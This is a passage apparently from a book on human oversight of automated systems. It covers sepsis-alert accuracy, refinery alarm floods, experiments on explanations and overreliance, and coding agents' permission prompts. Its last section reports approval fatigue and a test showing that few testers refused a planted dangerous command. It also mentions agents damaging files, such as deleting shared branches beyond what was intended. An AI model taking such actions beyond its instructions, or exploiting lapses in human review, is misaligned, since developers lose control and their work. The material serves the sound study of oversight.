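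Staff still had to deal with three to seven wrongly flagged patients for each correct one. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, a hospital would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues got a similar result for the untuned model at three hospitals around Boston, where 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis but sepsis followed only about 4% of individual alerts within eight hours. Their study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

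Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, without showing the scores to clinicians. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. The same patients had 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases of sepsis, depending on which of three standard definitions was used, so an alert can be correct under one definition and false under another.

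Most of these studies used a definition of sepsis that counts a case only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert can be counted as correct partly because it prompted a doctor to order them. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates had not changed when the new model came into use, which suggests that the effect was small. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

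As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The 2026 studies make a good case for replacing the first version, but none of them was designed to measure whether patients live longer with the second.

### Whether patients do better

To find out whether alerts save lives, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians received alerts with similar patients whose clinicians did not. Comparing death rates before and after a hospital installs a model gives weak evidence, since the hospital may have improved its care in other ways at the same time.

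The strongest claims for a learned system concern the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. TREWS shows clinicians which data caused an alert, and they confirm or dismiss it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the main study, by Adams and colleagues (2022), which covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) for those whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than for the rest.

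That is a large difference, but nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, points out that unmeasured differences between the patients could explain some of it. For example, clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the ward is quiet, and patients may get better care there in general. The TREWS study also compared quick responses with slower or missing ones, rather than hospitals with and without the system. Even if the whole difference is causal, it shows the benefit of acting promptly on an alert, which is not quite the same as the benefit of having the system.

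The 2026 commentary credits the results partly to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS. That seems reasonable, but the commentary also says that TREWS and the Epic model differ in their training data, targets and institutional support, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which measured treatment or outcomes rather than accuracy alone. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a learned alert can speed up treatment, at least in one hospital.

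The SCREEN trial measured deaths. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* gives the details. The researchers divided 45 wards in five hospitals into nine groups. At first, the alert ran in every ward but was hidden from staff. Every two months another group, in random order, began to show it to staff. This design, called a stepped wedge, gives every ward the alert eventually while allowing a fair comparison. Its weakness is that more wards have the alert later in the trial, so the analysis has to separate the alert's effect from other changes over time, which here included the COVID-19 pandemic.

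The SCREEN trial, published in JAMA in December 2024, covered about 60,000 patients and found a 15% lower relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alert. But the alert came from a written rule rather than a learned model, and a nurse could check that rule at the bedside from breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The trial therefore supports electronic screening for sepsis, but leaves open whether a learned model would save more or fewer lives than a simple rule.

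### What refineries learned about alarms

People who receive many alerts that need no action tend to stop answering alerts, even correct ones. Hospitals call this alert fatigue. According to the 2026 commentary, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If they were equally likely to acknowledge correct and incorrect alerts, a model that flagged 60% of cases would have brought only about 8% of cases to their attention.

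Industrial plants have had the same problem for decades. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, hours after an electrical storm disturbed the plant. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists several causes. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, much as at Three Mile Island. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made their response less effective. In its full report, the regulator counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The company also contributed by trying to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down.

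The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the US standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm per operator every 10 minutes and classes one or two in that time as manageable. For the first 10 minutes after a major upset, it recommends fewer than 10 alarms. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on both documents, defines an alarm flood as a rate that the operator can't manage, such as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. According to *Chemical Engineering*, an operator can handle 10 alarms in 10 minutes only for a short time, and only if the alarms are simple.

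Many plants were far above these limits, according to Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011):

| | EEMUA 191 | Oil and gas | Petrochemical | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

These limits can be met, however. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met the recommended average in normal operation, and about a quarter more were in the manageable range.

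Limiting the rate of alarms would not solve the hospitals' problem. The 6,971 flagged stays at Michigan come to about 22 a day across the whole health system, far below what EEMUA 191 allows for a single operator. The rate may still matter in a busy emergency department, because clinicians receive many other alerts and sepsis alerts cluster soon after patients arrive. But the main difference from a refinery is that a pressure alarm there reports a measurement, whereas a sepsis alert is a prediction. IChemE defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act, and the action a sepsis alert requires is usually to examine a patient who turns out not to have sepsis. A hospital standard would therefore need a minimum positive predictive value as well as a maximum rate.

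### What each remedy costs

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts without changing the threshold by muting an alert for some hours after it first appears. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and calculated that muting for eight hours would substantially reduce the total. But Tuttle and colleagues found that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and muting it can hide the alert that comes when sepsis is near. With eight hours of muting, the area under the curve for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They studied only one hospital network and an untuned model, but the same problem could occur wherever a false alert mutes a later correct one. A hospital could let the alert return if the score rose sharply, though staff would then see more alerts than with full muting.

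Under a single threshold, a patient who scores 26 and one who scores 90 can produce the same message, but ranking the alerts preserves the difference. Industrial guidance, as explained by the control-system maker ABB, suggests giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and the rest low. A hospital could list flagged patients in order of score, for someone to work through without interrupting everyone else. But staff may never reach the bottom of the list, and if the score partly reflects what clinicians already suspect, the patients nobody suspects are most likely to be there.

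An alert can show which results raised the score and when, as TREWS alerts do. This saves the clinician a search through the record and may expose a mistaken reading. But the evidence takes time to read, a short list has to omit most of the 66 inputs, and a plausible reason may make a wrong alert more convincing. Researchers have tested this last risk in experiments on explanations.

The last remedy is to make a named person responsible for answering each alert. The hospital in Aquino's article allowed consulting physicians to defer action on an alert, and when several clinicians share a patient, each may leave it to another. In a randomised project in an emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent sepsis warnings to a pharmacist as well as to the treating clinician, and patients received antibiotics sooner.

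By the Michigan figures, checking the 22 patients flagged per day would take a nurse roughly five and a half hours at 15 minutes each, though the hospital would need someone available on every shift. The nurse would find about four patients a week who had sepsis and were not going to get antibiotics in time, which may well justify a salary. But other staff might come to regard sepsis as the nurse's job and look for it less carefully themselves. That would be dangerous because the model gave no alert for 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

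## Experiments on explaining a model's predictions

A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to decide whether to believe it. Seeing the model's reason for the alert might help the nurse judge how much to trust it, but only if the nurse can tell a good reason from a bad one. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by giving them models that are sometimes badly wrong.

### A formula, a highlight or a paragraph

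People use "explanation" for several things that give the operator very different information. Take a learned model that predicts a sale price of $1.516 million for a 726-square-foot New York flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

The model may be simple enough to read. This one allows $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000:

3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000.

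The operator gets the whole calculation, so the explanation is necessarily faithful, meaning it shows what determined the output. But the formula leaves out everything the model doesn't use, such as the number of bedrooms, and doesn't explain why a bathroom should be worth $350,000.

If a model is too complex to read, engineers can use a separate method to estimate which parts of the input affected a prediction. A popular one, LIME, makes many small changes to the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The operator may then see the most influential words of a text highlighted, or a heat map of the most influential areas of an X-ray. These show the operator where to look but not how the model combined the parts, and the estimate may be wrong.

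A language model can also write a rationale in ordinary sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes two formats for physicians, a list of possible diagnoses and a "chain of thought" that sets out the steps towards an answer. A rationale is easy to read and can draw on medical knowledge that a heat map can't express. But it leaves out the model's calculation, and its steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

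### Pricing flats with a visible formula

The formula for the flat comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The experiments tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works.

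The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts, including the number of bedrooms, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted prices. Any difference between those four groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

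Participants practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

As expected, people who could see the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on the ten ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact version. People who adjusted the model's prices were less accurate than the model alone, so they would have done better to follow it. Even so, people with a model did better on these flats than the group without one.

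The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000, while the two-fact model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had three bathrooms. For the invented flat, people who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The published statistics imply an average difference of roughly $37,000, or 2.4% of the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 people and all prices divided by ten, showed the same pattern, with a difference of between 4% and 5%.

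The results for the real flat were less clear. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, although a later analysis found that those who saw it ended up further from the true price. The group without a model did best. Showing the formula therefore did only slight harm, but it did not help people catch large errors, as designers usually expect it to.

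Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat themselves before they saw any model, and showing the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the fourth, half of 800 participants saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who did not see it, people with the visible formula again stayed closer to the inflated price. The message improved people's estimates and removed the significant difference between visible and hidden formulas.

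This makes sense because a visible formula lets a person check the arithmetic, and the arithmetic was correct. The mistake was applying the formula to such a flat at all. The most obvious clue was that the flat had only one bedroom, but the number of bedrooms was not one of the two facts in the formula. An estate agent might have noticed this without help, but the experiments tested only laypeople, with one kind of model.

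### Heat maps and a biased diagnosis

Clinicians know far more about their task than these participants knew about property. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states in a web survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

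Clinicians first assessed two patients without a model, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with a model's predictions. For three patients, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

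| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without heat maps, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the accurate model raised it. Heat maps reduced this loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

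The researchers had tried to make the bias easy to see. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was using the wrong parts of the X-ray and stop relying on it. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

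This is strong evidence that operators can fail to act on a fault that a heat map reveals, but weaker evidence that heat maps are useless. The interval includes a benefit of up to 7.2 points, which would recover more than half of the loss. The participants were also younger than clinicians on average, and because they were answering a survey, they had no real patient to examine and faced no consequences for being wrong.

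### Better decisions or more agreement

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations helped people make better decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when an AI system is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it improves their score, whether or not they understand the explanation. In one of the earlier studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI system that gave explanations, but the AI system alone was right 87.0% of the time.

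Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Explanations for the reviews highlighted influential words or phrases. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments for both right and wrong answers.

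On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI system's recommendation and its confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%, better than either the people or the system alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, not a significant change. Explanations did not significantly improve results on the other two tasks either.

Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI system was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it lowered accuracy when the system was wrong. This is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. If a system is right 84% of the time, a gain of 1 percentage point on its correct answers offsets a loss of 84 ÷ 16 = 5.25 points on its wrong ones. Reporting only average accuracy can therefore hide a large increase in overreliance.

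The book reviews were an exception. When the AI system was wrong, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes made people wary.

They also tried an adaptive explanation, which added the case for the second most likely answer when the system's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with the system when it was uncertain, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. A person who doubts the system's answer must still find a better one. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who had adaptive explanations written by a person found the AI system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, although the group with explanations was no more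 accurate.

### Why people miss the errors

One proposed reason for these results, from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, is that people were shown too much information. If so, a designer should be able to help by removing detail or pointing out the important fact, as the red message did. But this explanation fits Jabbour's experiment less well, because a single heat map doesn't contain much to read.

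People may also treat an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners agreed with human explanations even when these were wrong. The results on the logic questions fit this account well, since a coherent argument for a wrong answer made people more likely to accept that answer. But clinicians who saw heat maps from a biased model did no worse than those who saw only its predictions, so an explanation doesn't always make a wrong answer more persuasive.

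The third account is that people don't check explanations because checking takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) points out that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. A person who has to read a passage to answer a question gains little from another passage that explains the answer. On this account, overreliance is a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, and explanations reduce it when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

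Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's 83.5% accuracy without AI in a pilot. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the suggested path, which crossed a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What happened to overreliance |
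|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze size, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes, but made no clear difference in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes |
| 2 | A highlighted path or written directions such as "left, up, right" | It was higher with written directions |
| 3 | How obvious the crossing of a wall was | It fell to zero when the rest of the path turned blue after a wall |
| 4 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | It was lower with the larger bonus |

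In the fifth study, people placed a higher value on explanations that were easy to read and on explanations for hard mazes.

This is good evidence against the view that explanations can't reduce overreliance. People who received the written directions relied on wrong suggestions about as often as people who received no explanation, which is also evidence against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence.

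This account has weaknesses. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the path would help in the medium mazes too, and it didn't. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough, but that explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers can measure the two kinds of effort beforehand. The finding of zero overreliance in the third study came from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. Even if those 45 decisions were independent, they could not rule out a true overreliance rate of about 6%.

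The larger difficulty is that a maze solution is unusually easy to check. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, and a path that reaches the exit without crossing one is right. A heat map can show that a model based its prediction of pneumonia only on the lungs, but the prediction could be wrong, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis. An explanation makes a hard decision easy to check only if it contains evidence about the answer, as a maze path does, but heat maps usually contain only evidence about the model.

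### When a check is worth making

A person who weighs costs and benefits will check an output if

cost of the check < chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × loss from an unnoticed error.

In an invented example, a clerk uses a learned system that sorts insurance claims. An error takes 60 minutes longer to put right later than if the clerk catches it now. The system is wrong 10% of the time, so accepting its output unchecked costs 0.10 × 60 = 6 minutes per claim on average. Sorting a claim by hand takes 8 minutes and catches every error. That isn't worth doing, so a sensible clerk will accept whatever the system suggests. An explanation changes the calculation only if it makes errors quick to find:

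| Situation | Minutes per check | Expected minutes saved | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk sorts the claim by hand | 8 | 0.10 × 100% × 60 = 6 | No |
| Explanation exposes 90% of errors | 2 | 0.10 × 90% × 60 = 5.4 | Yes |
| Explanation exposes 20% of errors | 2 | 0.10 × 20% × 60 = 1.2 | No |
| Explanation exposes 90%, system wrong 1% of the time | 2 | 0.01 × 90% × 60 = 0.54 | No |
| As above, but errors cost 600 minutes | 2 | 0.01 × 90% × 600 = 5.4 | Yes |

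The fourth row is another form of Endsley's automation conundrum. As the system becomes more reliable, the clerk has less reason to check it, even with a good explanation. This can happen without carelessness or loss of skill.

The calculation also depends on who bears the loss from an error. If the claimant bears it and the clerk has a daily quota, the clerk may lose almost nothing, and even a very quick check won't seem worthwhile. The larger bonus in the maze study worked because it made the participant share in the loss. An employer can do something similar by allowing time for checks and counting missed errors as well as completed claims.

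Designers can instead force people to think, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones, so overall performance did not improve. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so an employer might find it hard to keep such a design in use.

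### How an unfaithful explanation can hide a fault

The maze path always revealed the error because the researchers had built it to do so. A real explanation may omit the error. Suppose the operator pricing the three-bathroom flat can't see the formula and instead gets a written rationale, which attributes the high price to a nearby subway station, a nearby school and a low maintenance fee. The operator can confirm all three facts, but the two-fact model used none of them. The bathrooms, which the rationale doesn't mention, accounted for more than a million dollars of the model's price. Checking the rationale more carefully may therefore make the operator more confident in a bad price.

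Methods such as LIME approximate a complex model with a simple one near a single case. The approximation can't match the model everywhere, or engineers could use it instead of the model. An operator who sees only the highlighted words can't tell whether the approximation is good for that case, and it may be worst for unusual cases, where the operator most needs help.

Designers can test whether operators would notice an unfaithful explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one such test, in which the researchers created false explanations for ten cases by shuffling the links between patients' features and their supposed contributions to the recommended insulin dose. Clinicians then made decisions with these explanations without knowing they were false. If clinicians respond the same way to false and genuine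 explanations, the explanations are probably reassuring them without informing them.

Jabbour's heat maps showed that a faithful explanation isn't enough on its own. It gives operators a chance to find the fault, but they must still recognise it and have time to act on it.

### Which findings have held

The experiments on flats, reviews and mazes all predate 2023, and Jabbour and colleagues finished collecting their data in January of that year. None of these studies used a rationale written by a current language model. Newer work supports some of their conclusions more than others.

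The best-supported finding is that explanations often add little to average accuracy once people have seen the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and an explanation showing which parts of the scan had influenced the model. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, to be at low risk of bias, so much of the medical evidence for or against explanations is weak.

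Some favourable results come from tests that could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it included only cases where the advice was correct. Its results show that explanations can make people accept good advice, but not whether the same explanations would make them accept bad advice.

The claim that explanations generally increase overreliance has held up less well. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports cases in which a person and an AI system were both wrong about a radiology report, and the person switched to the right answer after seeing the system's explanation for its wrong answer. The explanation apparently made people reconsider their own judgement. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people evaluate tutoring, cites research in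 which causal explanations helped participants recognise an unreliable system. In the same research, a wrong picture and a wrong text together were especially misleading, but people became more suspicious when the two conflicted. This suggests that showing two independently produced explanations might help, but two explanations from the same faulty model may agree and mislead people more.

The newest work treats the effect of an explanation as dependent on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by revealing information in stages, and concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support. It also recommends measuring both how much people trust the system and whether they recover from its errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect the task to matter, since checking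 takes more effort in some tasks than in others. It would be premature to apply the results from mazes directly to language models.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that designers should build models people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She thinks explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. She gives examples from criminal justice, health care and computer vision.

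*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case. It defines a "black box" as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for a person to understand, which would include Epic's sepsis model even when it was a simple logistic regression. Machine learning developed largely for uses such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, the tutorial recommends always trying to build a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one. Most people never try, according to the tutorial, which doubts that an opaque model is ever necessary.

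Bainbridge asked for something similar when she wrote that a computer whose decisions people must check should use methods they can follow. In the experiment with flats, a readable model did not help people notice large errors. That result is a fair objection to putting the formula on the operator's screen, but not to most of Rudin's argument. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their misleading flats because they had read the formula and seen that it gave too much weight to bathrooms. A developer could have found the same flaw before anyone used the model, and either corrected it or added a warning for unusual flats.

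*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care based partly on whether a priest had visited the patient. If the hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could become wrong even though the patients were no different. A developer with time to study the model is much more likely to discover that it relies on these visits than a doctor who is treating a patient.

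Readability therefore moves some of the work from the operator to the developer, who can find a fault once instead of relying on every operator to notice it every time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest changes to the operator's screen: using a separate model to flag unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. These are proposals, although their third and fourth experiments give some support to the first two.

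Rudin's remedy is much harder to apply to large language models. A person can read the formula for the flat because it contains three numbers, while a large language model may contain many billions. Nobody has produced a readable model that can summarise a contract or answer an open question nearly as well, so insisting on one usually means giving up the task. But this doesn't justify using an opaque model for every task. A hospital that wants to predict sepsis from a few dozen measurements can still test whether a readable model does as well, and shouldn't use a language model merely because it can write a convincing reason for each alert.

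When only a language model can do the job, designers can still make its answers easier to check. If a model's answer is that a contract allows early termination, a lawyer may take almost as long to assess a paragraph of reasoning as to read the contract. With an exact quotation and a page number, the lawyer can confirm in a minute that the clause exists, but will still need to look for another clause that overrides it.

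## Coding agents that ask a person to approve their actions

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, change them and run programs. The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before the agent carries it out. A developer supervising an agent may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often about commands whose effects are hard to see.

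### From a task to a prompt

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax and to fix it. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The model searches the project and reads the files that seem relevant.
2. It proposes an action, such as changing a line in a file or running the project's tests with a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer.
3. The program that connects the model to the computer compares the action with its permission rules. If the rules allow the action, the program carries it out. Otherwise, it stops and shows the developer a prompt.
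4. The developer allows the action once, allows all actions of that kind from then on, or refuses.
5. The model receives the result, such as a failed test, and proposes its next action.

An agent's permission rules determine how often the developer has to answer its requests. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could originally read files and run a few harmless commands without asking, but it needed approval for most other operations. Those operations were at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, since the agent performed them only with the person's approval.

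### What the command leaves out

To decide well whether to approve a command, the developer needs to know what it will do, how far its effects will reach, whether they are reversible, and whether the action is part of the task. The developer may not be able to tell any of this from the command's text.

| What to know | Example | What the developer can't tell from the command |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | `python3 setup.py` | What the code in the file does |
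| Reach | Sending code to an online repository | Whether the repository is private or public |
| Reversibility | `git reset --hard`, which discards unsaved changes | Whether there is any unsaved work to lose |
| Fit | Deleting shared branches (separate lines of work) when asked to "clean up old branches" | Whether the person meant only the copies on their own machine |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Inadequate user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often approval prompts prevent damage.

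According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while requests to edit a file come with a preview of the changes. The developer therefore gets more information about edits, which are usually easy to undo, than about commands, which may not be.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants relied mainly on what they could observe and review to understand what agents did, and were less sure about agents' decisions and use of data. They said they considered an action's scope, risk and fit with the task, and their own familiarity with the agent. The researchers recommend showing more clearly whether an action can be reversed, and distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing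 a whole approach. Without that distinction, a developer who refuses one way of deleting a file may soon be asked to approve another.

### What Anthropic has measured

Much of the available data on how people answer approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which is reporting on its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a developer who studies every one will also approve 97. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, but they may also reject a safe plan because they would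 prefer a different design.

A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

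The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obvious. The decline during a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest workers. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that an unaided prompt looks like a weak safeguard.

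Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

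The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, so the comparison is partly between ordinary newcomers and very heavy users. Heavy users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

An interruption does not necessarily mean that the user noticed something dangerous. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures show that experienced users still take part in the work, but they do not show whether those users would notice a harmful command.

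### A prompt for every action

A person may know something that no rule contains, such as that last night's backup failed. If the agent asks before every action, the person can use that knowledge to prevent damage. This may be the best arrangement for a short job on an important system, where the developer has time to read each request.

In longer jobs, people develop approval fatigue, much as hospital staff develop alert fatigue, and find ways to stop the prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Many, for example, allowed any command that starts Python, which amounts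 to allowing almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

If a coding agent asks for approval of every action, the developer may end up letting it act without asking at all. The developer then makes one large decision, often in irritation, instead of many small ones.

### A boundary instead of a question

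A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent can act without asking. In the version Anthropic introduced in 2025, commands could write only to the project's directory and connect only to approved servers. The developer got a prompt when a command tried to go further. The operating system enforces these limits on every program that a command starts, so the developer can contain `setup.py` without working out what it will do.

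Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but this figure doesn't measure the effect on safety. The company doesn't say how many employees or sessions the figure covered, or whether anyone would have refused any of the requests that the sandbox eliminated.

In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, which predates coding agents, Manheim (2018) argues that requiring a person to approve each decision often defeats the purpose of using a fast machine. Where engineers fully understand a system's dynamics, they can instead prove that it will stay safe within certain limits. For example, an automated car could drive in any style as long as it kept enough distance to stop. Financial markets use a cruder method, the "circuit breaker", which limits how far prices can move and doesn't require anyone to understand why. Manheim proposes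 limits that people adjust as conditions change, at a pace they can manage.

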